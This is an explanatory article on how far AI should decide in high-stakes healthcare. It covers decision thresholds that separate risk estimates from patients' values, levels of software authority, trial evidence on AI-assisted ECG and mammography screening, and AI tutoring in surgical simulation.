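# What AI may decide in high-stakes healthcare: data analysis and value judgements

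## What separates analysing data from making a value judgement?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare is software that reads scans, estimates a patient's risk of disease, scores the skills of trainee surgeons or answers clinical questions in ordinary language. Many clinicians and some laws accept such software for analysis but leave to people the decisions that weigh one good against another, such as longer survival against comfort. This division has roots in medical decision analysis, a field that began in the 1950s and separates a clinical choice into what is likely to happen and how much each possible result matters to the people it affects. People disagree about whether AI should only estimate what is likely to happen or also make some of the judgements about how much the results matter.

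Urologists generally advise a biopsy for men whose blood test shows a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate cancer can increase. Only a small proportion of these men have high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment, and the biopsy is invasive and painful and carries a risk of sepsis. Researchers have therefore looked for models that combine several markers into a probability of high-grade cancer. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) works through a hypothetical one. Suppose such a model puts a man's risk at 15%. Even if that figure is accurate, he still does not know whether to have the biopsy. As Vickers and colleagues point out, a model is no use for making the decision if nobody can tell whether a predicted risk is high or low.

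Estimating the 15% is data analysis, which means working out what is the case or what is likely to happen, whether the output is a diagnosis, a risk or a skill score. Deciding how bad a missed cancer would be compared with a needless biopsy is a value judgement, which is a judgement about how good or bad an outcome is, or about whose interests count for how much. Someone also has to decide whether the biopsy goes ahead, and the power to do so is decision-making authority. A person or a machine can inform or advise without having any.

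### Probability and utility

Decision analysts separate facts from values by using probabilities for the facts and utilities for the values. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. The analyst lists the available choices and the outcomes each could lead to, then gives every outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good or bad that outcome is to a given person. For each choice, the analyst multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected utility. The analyst then recommends the choice with the highest expected utility.

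Utilities are usually measured by asking people. In the standard gamble, an interviewer asks a person to choose between living for some number of years in a worse state of health, for certain, and taking a gamble between living those years in normal health and dying. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference. If this happens when the chance of normal health is 0.9, the person's utility for the worse state is 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1. The time trade-off instead measures how many years of good health a person would accept in place of a longer life in poor health.

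These interviews are slow, and Yu and colleagues note that the answers can change with how the question is framed. Researchers often use averages from population surveys instead, but these may not match the individual patient.

Anyone with follow-up records can check a model's probabilities by counting outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 women a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 of them should have it. No such record exists for checking utilities. An interviewer can measure a utility badly, and a patient can misjudge how a disability would feel, but two people who agree on every fact may still hold different utilities without either being mistaken.

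### The treatment threshold

The two numbers meet in a formula that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the reasoning. Two choices and two possible states of the patient make four results, each with a utility:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
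| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

The benefit of treating a sick patient, B, is U1 − U3. The harm of treating a healthy one, H, is U4 − U2. If p is the probability of disease, then treating has an expected utility of pU1 + (1 − p)U2, and not treating has pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Subtracting the second from the first leaves pB − (1 − p)H. So treatment is the better choice whenever

pB > (1 − p)H

and the two choices are level at the probability p* where p*B = (1 − p*)H, which rearranges to

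p* = H / (H + B).

This p* is the treatment threshold. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so the units can be anything. A threshold of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9, which Vickers and colleagues read as the doctor's view that missing a high-grade cancer is nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy.

Thresholds differ widely across medicine, for reasons most people would accept. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. When a further test is available, the doctor can also test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), also by Pauker and Kassirer, derives two thresholds for this situation. The doctor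 withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between.

Suppose the prostate model gives two men the same 15% risk, and "treat" means having the biopsy. Both would gain equally from an early diagnosis, so B is 9 for each. The first man regards a needless biopsy as a nuisance and sets H at 1. His threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, so he should have the biopsy. The second man faces the same chance of complications but minds the procedure three times as much, so his H is 3. His threshold is 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%, so he should not have it. The expected gain is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 for both men, while the expected loss is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for the first and 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 for the second. A more accurate model would make the two men agree only if it moved the risk below 10% or above 25%.

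Vickers and colleagues would consider the second man unreasonable. They stop their chart at 20% because they think no patient or doctor could reasonably demand a higher risk of high-grade cancer before accepting a biopsy. But *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings*, which reports a prostate model built on scans and PSA, tests thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%, and says a higher one may suit men who care more about avoiding biopsy or who have other serious illnesses. Compared with a fixed PSA-based rule, a 25% threshold spared 44 men a biopsy without missing any additional significant cancers. A 30% threshold spared 65 and missed 6 more cancers. These counts don't settle whether avoiding the 21 extra biopsies is worth missing the 6 cancers.

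B and H are not pure values, though. Each mixes facts (how often a biopsy causes sepsis, how well early treatment works) with a judgement of how much those things matter. Djulbegovic and colleagues separate the two in an example about anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but cause bleeding. The patients have already had one clot and must decide whether to stay on the drug. In the trial that the example draws on, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, against 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The added risk of bleeding was 4.8%. Let v be how bad a bleed is compared with a clot. The drug is worth taking when the clots it prevents outweigh the bleeds it causes, that is, when

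risk of another clot × 0.812 > v × 0.048.

Everything in that line except v is an estimate from trial data or a prediction about the patient. For someone who thinks a bleed and a clot are equally bad, v is 1 and the threshold is a 5.9% risk of another clot. Most patients rate a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. The same research also found patients who would tolerate no extra bleeding, so no risk of a clot would justify the drug for them. Whether a patient with a 3% risk should take the drug therefore depends entirely on v.

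This example needs its own formula because the classic one assumes that the disease, such as prostate cancer, is either present or absent at the time of the decision. A second clot would occur later, and the drug is given to prevent it, so the classic formula would count the clot twice, as the disease and as the harm the disease does. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this mistake yields a threshold of 83%, which no guideline recommends and no clinician follows.

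In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) argue against letting a statistician pick the threshold that makes the fewest errors. Their example is a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In their data the fewest-errors threshold is 31%, but choosing it assumes that a missed cancer and a needless operation are equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. They instead estimate that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or suffer severe illness, against 15% of women whose cancer is found, so the benefit of finding a cancer (B) is 80. A needless operation causes severe harm in 5% of cases, so its harm (H) is 5, and the threshold is H / (B + H) = 5 / 85, or 6%. Of every 100 women with cancer, the 31% threshold misses about 12 and the 6% threshold about 2. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms: of every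 100 women with benign tumours, about 39 fall above it, compared with about 15 above the higher one.

Even the 6% is less factual than it looks. It counts every death and every severe complication as the same size of loss, and a patient might well not. Wynants and colleagues suggest that a more risk-averse person could go as low as 1%, and they conclude that the threshold is not part of the model at all. The same model can serve people with different thresholds, provided that it reports the risk itself and not just a label of "high" or "low". (Values can enter a model earlier too, for instance through the choice of what it predicts.)

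### The four principles

The standard vocabulary of medical ethics comes from four principles that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In the prostate case, beneficence favours finding a curable cancer, and nonmaleficence counts against an invasive procedure on a man who may be healthy. These two principles correspond roughly to B and H.

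The other two principles, autonomy and justice, fit the formula less neatly. Autonomy affects whose utilities go into it, and also gives the man a right to refuse a biopsy even when the calculation supports one. Justice brings in people outside the consultation. Wynants and colleagues note that where specialist care has long waiting lists, a false positive does more harm because it delays treatment for a patient who needs it. The four principles have no fixed ranking or weights, so two clinicians can endorse all of them and still disagree about the biopsy.

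### Levels of authority

None of this determines whether a person or a machine should make the decision. Engineers have been grading how much authority machines have since at least 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-step scale from full human control to full automation. Four steps are enough for medicine: an AI system can inform, recommend, act unless someone vetoes the action, or act alone.

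The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their work, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which its editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts medical software along similar lines. The fit is close but imperfect:

| Level | What the software does | What the clinician does | Nearest AMA category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informs | Supplies a finding, measurement or risk score | Interprets it and chooses | Assistive or augmentative |
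| Recommends | Names a diagnosis or a course of action | Accepts or rejects it | Autonomous, Level I |
| Acts unless vetoed | Gives notice of an action, then carries it out | Can stop it beforehand | Autonomous, Level II |
| Acts alone | Starts the action without waiting | Reviews results and may step in | Autonomous, Level III |

At Level I, "autonomous" means that the software interprets the data by itself, but a physician must still accept or reject what it recommends. Even at Level III, the AMA expects a physician to oversee performance. The categories matter in practice because payment depends on codes. The panel had accepted 43 AI codes by mid-2026, up from one in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

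The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, advises that automation should do no more than suggest a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. That rule is sensible, but it is based on uncertainty and risk and doesn't account for values. People can disagree about values even when there is little uncertainty, as when everyone knows what a treatment will do but the family cannot agree on whether it is worth it.

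Other critics object to the single scale itself. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that more automation need not mean less human control, and plots the two on separate axes. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly argues that a single autonomy label for a hospital robot can hide who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions and who remains accountable.

How much a decision depends on values should be rated separately from how much authority the machine has, because the two vary independently. For example, *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) classes software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease as autonomous, because it delivers a diagnosis that no physician has to interpret. But whether an eye shows the disease is a narrow and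 mostly factual question, and a doctor and patient can still decide what to do about the diagnosis.

A chatbot with no power to prescribe can still be advising mostly on matters of value. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is short, at the 10th percentile for his age, with a borderline growth hormone test and no known cause. Two years of daily injections might add a couple of centimetres to his adult height, or nothing, and the treatment has rare side effects. The boy may think the chance is worth the trouble, while his doctor, his parents and the insurer may each weigh it differently.

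Software can also have a lot of authority over decisions that depend heavily on values. For example, software that booked a biopsy for every man with a cancer risk above 10% would apply the value judgement that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, whether or not each man agreed.

### Two kinds of AI system

Developers build the prostate model and the chatbot differently, which affects how easily anyone can separate facts from values in their output. A predictive model takes a fixed set of inputs, such as age, a blood marker and tumour size, and returns one estimate. Researchers can test that estimate against what happened to patients. The threshold for acting on the estimate is not part of the model, so a patient can dispute it separately.

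A large language model is an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. Yu and colleagues describe how developers first train the model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and then fine-tune it. In fine-tuning, contractors write example answers for the model to imitate, and raters rank its outputs so that further training can make it produce more of the kind they prefer. This second stage changes the model's behaviour a great deal. Raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), to those of its predecessor GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

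Given the boy's case, such a model will produce a default recommendation that reflects both the text and the tuning. Yu and colleagues gave the same case to GPT-4, then a leading model, and asked it to respond as the treating physician, the insurance company and the boy's parents, to show how an instruction can steer it towards one party's values. The recommendation combines the probability and the weighing in fluent prose, with no visible B or H for the boy to correct. Someone who simply asks what to do gets both at once, though a careful user can ask for the risk alone and do the weighing separately.

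## Why can machines find patterns that clinicians miss?

Leaving the probabilities to software makes sense only if software estimates some of them better than clinicians do. It does so in several kinds of test, because clinicians have limited attention and memory, rarely learn what happened to their patients, and have teachers who can pass on only the signs that are already known. A model trained on a large set of records avoids some of these limits, but it can also learn patterns that hold in the records and would be dangerous to act on.

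### Attention

In 2013 the psychologist Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that only four of the radiologists noticed it. Eye-tracking showed that most of the others had looked straight at it.

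Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. People concentrating on one thing fail to see another that seems obvious afterwards. None of the untrained people who did the same task saw the gorilla, so expertise may have helped a little. However, *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can also make the blindness worse.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five such studies in radiology. In some of them, the unexpected object was a medically important finding, such as a large breast mass, rather than a gorilla. Radiologists who spot one abnormality also become less likely to notice a second in the same image. Screening is repetitive too. Radiologists in programmes like Germany's read hundreds of breast images a week, most of which show no cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography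 screening*.

Software runs the same calculation on every part of every image, from the first scan of the day to the last. But its scope is narrower than a radiologist's. A program trained only to find lung nodules would not have reported the gorilla or the breast mass either.

### Signals nobody had taught

Cardiologists could not see a weak heart in an electrocardiogram (ECG), however closely they looked. An ECG is a routine test that records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors normally diagnose a weak heart with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out at each beat. Between 3% and 6% of people have a weak heart without symptoms. The condition is treatable, but scanning everyone would cost too much.

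Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, used data from 44,959 patients at the Mayo Clinic in the US who had had both an ECG and a heart ultrasound. They trained a neural network to predict from the ECG alone whether a patient's ejection fraction was 35% or lower, which indicates weak pumping. A neural network is a model that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the answers supplied. Here the answers came from the ultrasound, so nobody had to know what to look for in the ECG. On 52,870 other patients, the network flagged 86.3% of those with weak pumping and cleared 85.7% of those without it.

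Some of the network's false alarms may have been early warnings. Patients with a normal ultrasound but a flagged ECG were about four times as likely to later develop weak heart pumping as patients the network had cleared. The network may have detected disease before the ultrasound could, or picked up something that merely goes along with later heart trouble.

Those 2019 figures are out of date, and they make the test sound better than it would be for screening. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 people have a weak heart. At that accuracy, the network would flag about 26 of them along with 139 people without the condition, so only about 16% of those flagged would have it.

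Randomised trials have since tested whether doctors who receive the network's results find more patients. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* summarises the first, which finished in 2021 and covered 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Doctors who saw the AI result diagnosed a low ejection fraction (50% or below, a looser definition) in 2.1% of patients, against 1.6% under usual care. A Taiwanese trial with 13,631 hospital inpatients, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), found 1.5% against 1.1%. Doctors in the AI groups did not order noticeably more ultrasounds in either trial, so they seem to have found the extra cases by making better choices about which patients to scan.

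*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled these two trials with a third among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. AI screening raised new diagnoses by 36%, or one extra case for every 204 people screened. The paper rates the certainty of this result as high in its text but low in its table. The lower rating is easier to defend because clinicians could not be blinded to the AI results, and the Nigerian trial added a digital stethoscope and gave everyone in its AI group an ultrasound.

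The trials also focused on diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, notes that neither the 2021 trial nor the Taiwanese one was designed to show that patients live longer or stay out of hospital.

### Memory and small clues

Textbooks describe signs that were strong enough for somebody to notice, but many real associations are too weak for that. For example, a faint feature might appear in 26% of patients with a disease and 20% of patients without it. Seeing the feature multiplies the odds of disease by 26/20, or 1.3, which raises a 3% risk to just under 4%. No doctor would notice such a difference from experience, and a researcher would need roughly 770 patients in each group for a good chance of confirming it.

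Ten such features are another matter. If they are independent of one another and a patient has all ten, the odds go up by

1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8,

and the 3% risk becomes 30%. Real features overlap, so the true gain would be smaller, but with enough cases a model can learn the overlaps as well.

The number of cases that models learn from has grown a good deal since 2019. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* describes EchoNext, a newer model that looks for several kinds of structural heart disease in an ECG. EchoNext learned from more than a million ECGs paired with ultrasound results, from over 230,000 patients at eight New York hospitals. A cardiologist who read 50 ECGs every working day would need about 80 years to read a million, and most of those ECGs would have no ultrasound result to learn from.

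In a comparison reported by AJMC (2025), a US journal of managed care, EchoNext alone did better than cardiologists, including those who could see its output. That suggests the model's output contained information the cardiologists lacked, and that they didn't make full use of it when they could see it. Almost 90% of the patients in the study were white, so the model's performance in other groups is less certain.

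### Missing feedback

People improve at a judgement when they find out soon afterwards whether they were right. A doctor who sends a patient home often never learns whether that was right. The patient may get worse and go to a different hospital, or recover and have no reason to call.

In breast screening, radiologists can wait a long time to learn whether they were right. When a radiologist clears a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and the woman is diagnosed with breast cancer before her next screening is due, doctors call the cancer an interval cancer. It may take two years to appear, and a different doctor will probably find it. Even then, the radiologist may have little to learn from it. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports on a review in which radiologists re-examined the original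 mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme. They still found no sign of cancer in 82 of them, and the other 37 were possible misses.

Developers can link each old scan to what happened later, so patients who went home count as much in training as those who stayed in hospital. But this works only if someone recorded the outcome. Attia and colleagues' network learned only from patients who had had an ultrasound, which doctors usually order because they already suspect a problem. The network couldn't learn from people whom no doctor thought to investigate, so a model trained this way can miss some of the same patients that clinicians miss.

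### The training target

A model learns to reproduce the answers its developers train it on. If those answers are radiologists' grades, the best it can do is agree perfectly with the radiologists. Training doesn't reward it for detecting anything the grades leave out.

Yu and colleagues cite a study of knee X-rays in which researchers chose a different target. In the US, Black patients with osteoarthritis, a wearing of the joint, report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays receive the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grade might miss something inside it. Radiologists grade the X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4 that was developed in white British populations in the 1950s.

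To find out, the researchers took X-rays from 4,172 patients and trained a network mainly to predict how much pain each patient reported in each knee, with the radiologists' measurements as a secondary target. They then tested it on 1,295 patients who were not in the training data. In this group, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

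The choice of training patients mattered as well as the choice of target. When the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Networks trained on groups of the same size that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

The network found features of the X-ray that go with pain, but these features may not cause the pain, and the researchers could not identify them. They ruled out some obvious shortcuts. For example, the score still predicted pain among patients of the same race or income, so the network was not merely recognising who was Black or poor. The score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, so most of the variation is unexplained by either. Still, the 2021 study undermines the assumption that pain without a matching grade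 must come from outside the knee.

### Breast screening today

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies breast screening and colonoscopy as the sources of the best evidence from everyday care. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

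An interim report on the first 80,033 women showed only that detection had not fallen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, after two years of follow-up for every woman. The table also includes the trial's detection rates, as cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

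| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more missed cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rise in interval cancers of up to 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out a 20% rise but does not establish a fall, because the confidence interval includes 1. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the announcement from the team's own university, Lund, reports fewer missed cancers, 82 with AI support against 93 without. The counts are correct, but chance could easily produce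 a difference of 11.

The rise in sensitivity is harder to explain by chance (p = 0.031). Most of it comes from extra cancers found at screening, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should show how many were worth finding early.

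The result may not hold everywhere. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and that the researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. After the knee study, the lack of race and ethnicity data is hard to dismiss.

Radiologists read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial measured people and software working together. A Norwegian study from 2026, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, comes closer to testing what software can detect on scans that people first read as normal. It ran two versions of a commercial model on past mammograms. About 45% of the interval cancers had the highest risk score, 10, on a mammogram that radiologists had cleared.

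A score of 10 is a reason to look again, not a diagnosis, because healthy women receive it too. The newer version was no better than the older one at giving interval cancers the top score (44.5% against 45.0%), although it gave that score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found (93.5% against 87.1%). Many of the remaining interval cancers may have left no trace on the earlier mammogram.

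One way to act on such a score is to offer a better scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which researchers invited women with a clear mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned them to have an extra MRI scan or not. The trial's main measure is how many women in each group have advanced breast cancer within 27 months.

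### When a real pattern misleads

In the 1990s, researchers in the US trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care because they were at such high risk, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

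The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that acted on it would have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The model estimated the chance that an asthmatic patient dies *given the care such patients usually get*, but to decide whom to admit, the hospital needed the chance that the patient dies *if sent home*. Suppose asthmatic patients have a 5% risk of dying with their usual care and a 25% risk if sent home, while other patients have a 10% risk. The records show the 5% but not the 25%, so collecting more of them would only measure the 5% more precisely, and testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would only confirm that it predicts the 5% accurately.

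The team had also trained a neural network that was more accurate than their simpler models, but they decided not to use it on patients because nobody could see what other patterns like this it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up separate contributions from each factor and from some pairs of factors, so a doctor can see the contribution from asthma and remove it.

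That remedy works only if a doctor recognises the mistake. Doctors can do this with asthma because they already know it is dangerous. But nobody knows which features of an ECG indicate a weak heart, or which features of a knee X-ray go with pain, so doctors cannot spot a mistake in those patterns. The patterns that clinicians had missed, which make AI most useful, are therefore the hardest for them to check.

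Researchers can also test a model on patients from another hospital, where doctors may treat people differently. The study of EchoNext's transportability did this with a smaller version of the model. Researchers can also run a trial in which doctors act on the output. Such trials showed that the ECG and mammography software help doctors find disease, but the knee model has not had such a test. Even a trial result can go out of date, because changes in medical practice or in the patients can make a reliable model inaccurate, as Yu and colleagues warn. If hospitals stopped giving asthmatic patients intensive care, the pneumonia model's estimate for them would soon be badly wrong.

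### From estimate to choice

A model that passes these checks gives a better estimate, and sometimes that nearly settles what to do. In the two trials with usable figures, about 20% and 34% of the patients who had an ultrasound after a flagged ECG had a low ejection fraction. An ultrasound is painless, so few people would refuse one at those odds.

Knee replacement is a harder choice. In the knee study, researchers simulated what would happen if surgeons picked candidates by the network's score instead of the radiologists' grade. The share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery doubled, from 11% to 22%. The researchers called this speculative because they had not observed how surgeons and patients decide. Even from a well-tested score, a patient could learn only how likely it is that the pain comes from the knee and that an operation would relieve it. Two patients with the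 same score could still reasonably choose differently, like the two men considering a biopsy.

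## What has AI been trusted to judge in medical simulation?

Clinicians and software also share work in medical simulation, where trainees practise on a manikin, an actor or a computer model instead of a patient, so a mistake harms nobody. Simulation also lets teachers schedule emergencies that trainees might otherwise never meet. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a 2026 review, a surgeon can finish training without seeing certain catastrophic complications often enough to respond to them reliably. The review also notes that a simulator does not fully reproduce the emotional pressure of a real operation or the behaviour of a real team.

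Much of the learning happens after the simulation, in debriefing, a guided discussion of what trainees did and why. *TeamVision* (Echeverria, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes why debriefing is hard to do well. During the simulation, the teacher has to follow several people at once, compare their actions with the aims of the lesson and sometimes run the equipment. The teacher then leads the discussion largely from memory, with little time to prepare.

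Software can record a whole training session. In surgical simulators, it has also scored trainees, picked out which mistakes to correct and given them instructions on what to change.

### Turning hand movements into a score

The best-studied system comes from a laboratory at McGill University in Montreal. Students there remove a simulated brain tumour on a virtual reality machine called NeuroVR, using two handles that push back against their hands. One handle acts as an aspirator, which breaks up tissue and sucks it out, and the other as forceps that seal bleeding vessels. The students try to remove the whole tumour with as little bleeding and damage to healthy brain as possible.

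The laboratory's Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS) scores the attempt. It is a neural network trained on recordings of neurosurgeons and medical students. Every 0.2 seconds it takes 16 measurements from the simulator and returns a number between −1 (novice) and 1 (expert). A five-minute practice produces about 1,500 numbers, and their average is the student's score. An average below 0 counts as novice level, and senior experts score above 0.33 (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*).

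ICEMS can also coach. Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, explain that five further networks each cover one aspect of the work:

- the risk of bleeding
- the risk of injuring healthy tissue
- the force on the aspirator
- the force on the forceps
- the distance between the two instrument tips

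Each network estimates the value an expert would have at that moment. If the student's value stays more than one standard deviation from that estimate for at least a second, the system counts an error and plays a spoken instruction.

A score near 1 therefore means that the student handles the instruments much as the recorded neurosurgeons did, not that the operation went well. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that a trainee can use the instruments correctly and still leave too much tumour behind. *Continuous monitoring of surgical bimanual expertise using deep neural networks*, the paper on the system's design, notes that experts' technique can at times share features with that of less skilled people.

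Surgical teachers could already grade technique with the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS). In the McGill trials, experts who did not know how a student had trained used it to rate a video of the student's operation. They gave scores on a seven-point scale in six categories, including instrument handling, care with tissue and overall performance.

Human ratings can be unreliable. In the 2024 trial, the two raters ranked students in only loosely similar orders (a correlation of 0.26). They gave the same rating hardly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructors in the 2022 trial, who had practised with the scale beforehand, did better, with a reliability of 0.84 on a different measure.

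### Software against human teachers

Fazlollahi and colleagues ran the first of three McGill trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 70 medical students who had no surgical experience. They randomly assigned 23 students to an AI tutor, 24 to a human instructor who watched remotely, and 23 to no feedback. Every student removed five practice tumours and then a more realistic one, which took up to 13 minutes.

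The tutor was an older program, the Virtual Operative Assistant, and ICEMS only did the scoring. Between attempts, the tutor gave students feedback on two measures of safety (bleeding and the greatest force on the forceps) and two of movement (how sharply the forceps accelerated and how far apart the tips were). Students had to reach expert level on the safety measures before the program let them work on movement. The human instructors were senior neurosurgery residents, doctors still training as specialists, who didn't know which measures the AI used.

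By the end of practice, the AI group averaged 0.14 on ICEMS, against −0.62 for the instructors' students and −0.56 for students without feedback. On the realistic tumour, the AI group still scored 0.53 higher than the instructors' students. The blinded raters found a much smaller difference between these two groups, giving the AI group 4.63 out of 7 and the instructors' group 4.40, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78).

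The two results differ partly because each group was taught skills measured by a different assessment. The AI tutor taught four of the 16 ICEMS measures, while the instructors taught all six OSATS categories. Fazlollahi and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that using either assessment alone could favour one group. But the AI group also improved on eight measures that its tutor had not taught, so it learned more than the four lessons covered. The instructors may also have taught less well over a video link than in person.

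Yilmaz and colleagues compared ICEMS with in-person instructors, analysing 97 students in three groups. ICEMS gave 33 of them spoken guidance during practice and afterwards showed them ten-second clips of their errors. Another 32 had a resident beside them who could explain strategy, correct them as they worked and demonstrate a technique. The remaining 32 saw only their scores after each attempt.

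At the fifth practice, the AI group was 0.33 ahead of the residents' students and 0.27 ahead of the students who only saw scores. But on the realistic tumour, ICEMS scores did not differ significantly between the AI group (−0.23), the residents' group (−0.26) and the scores-only group (−0.34). OSATS ratings also did not differ significantly between the AI group (4.30) and the residents' group (4.11). The trial was too small to show that teaching by AI and teaching by residents are equally good.

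The residents' students pressed harder with the forceps after training than before, and their risk of injuring healthy tissue rose. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that the residents had little information about how hard a student was pressing, and may have been concentrating on the student's other hand. A simulator measures that force directly, so it could show the measurement to the teacher.

### Giving the data to the teacher

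The third trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025), tested this arrangement and analysed data from 87 medical students in three groups. ICEMS detected errors in all three groups, but the students received instruction in different ways. When a resident taught, coloured indicators on a display showed which error ICEMS had found.

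| Who spoke to the student | Whose words | Students | ICEMS score on the realistic tumour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICEMS | The software's | 30 | −0.35 |
| A resident | The software's, read out exactly | 29 | −0.32 |
| A resident | The resident's own | 28 | −0.14 |

Students whose resident could choose the words scored 0.20 higher than students taught by software alone (p = 0.02) and 0.18 higher than students whose resident read from the script, though the second difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). They also had a lower risk of causing bleeding or injury than the software-only group. The three groups' overall scores did not differ significantly on the last practice tumour, which students attempted without feedback. Giglio and colleagues think the students may have been tired by then. All three groups were still at novice level on the realistic tumour.

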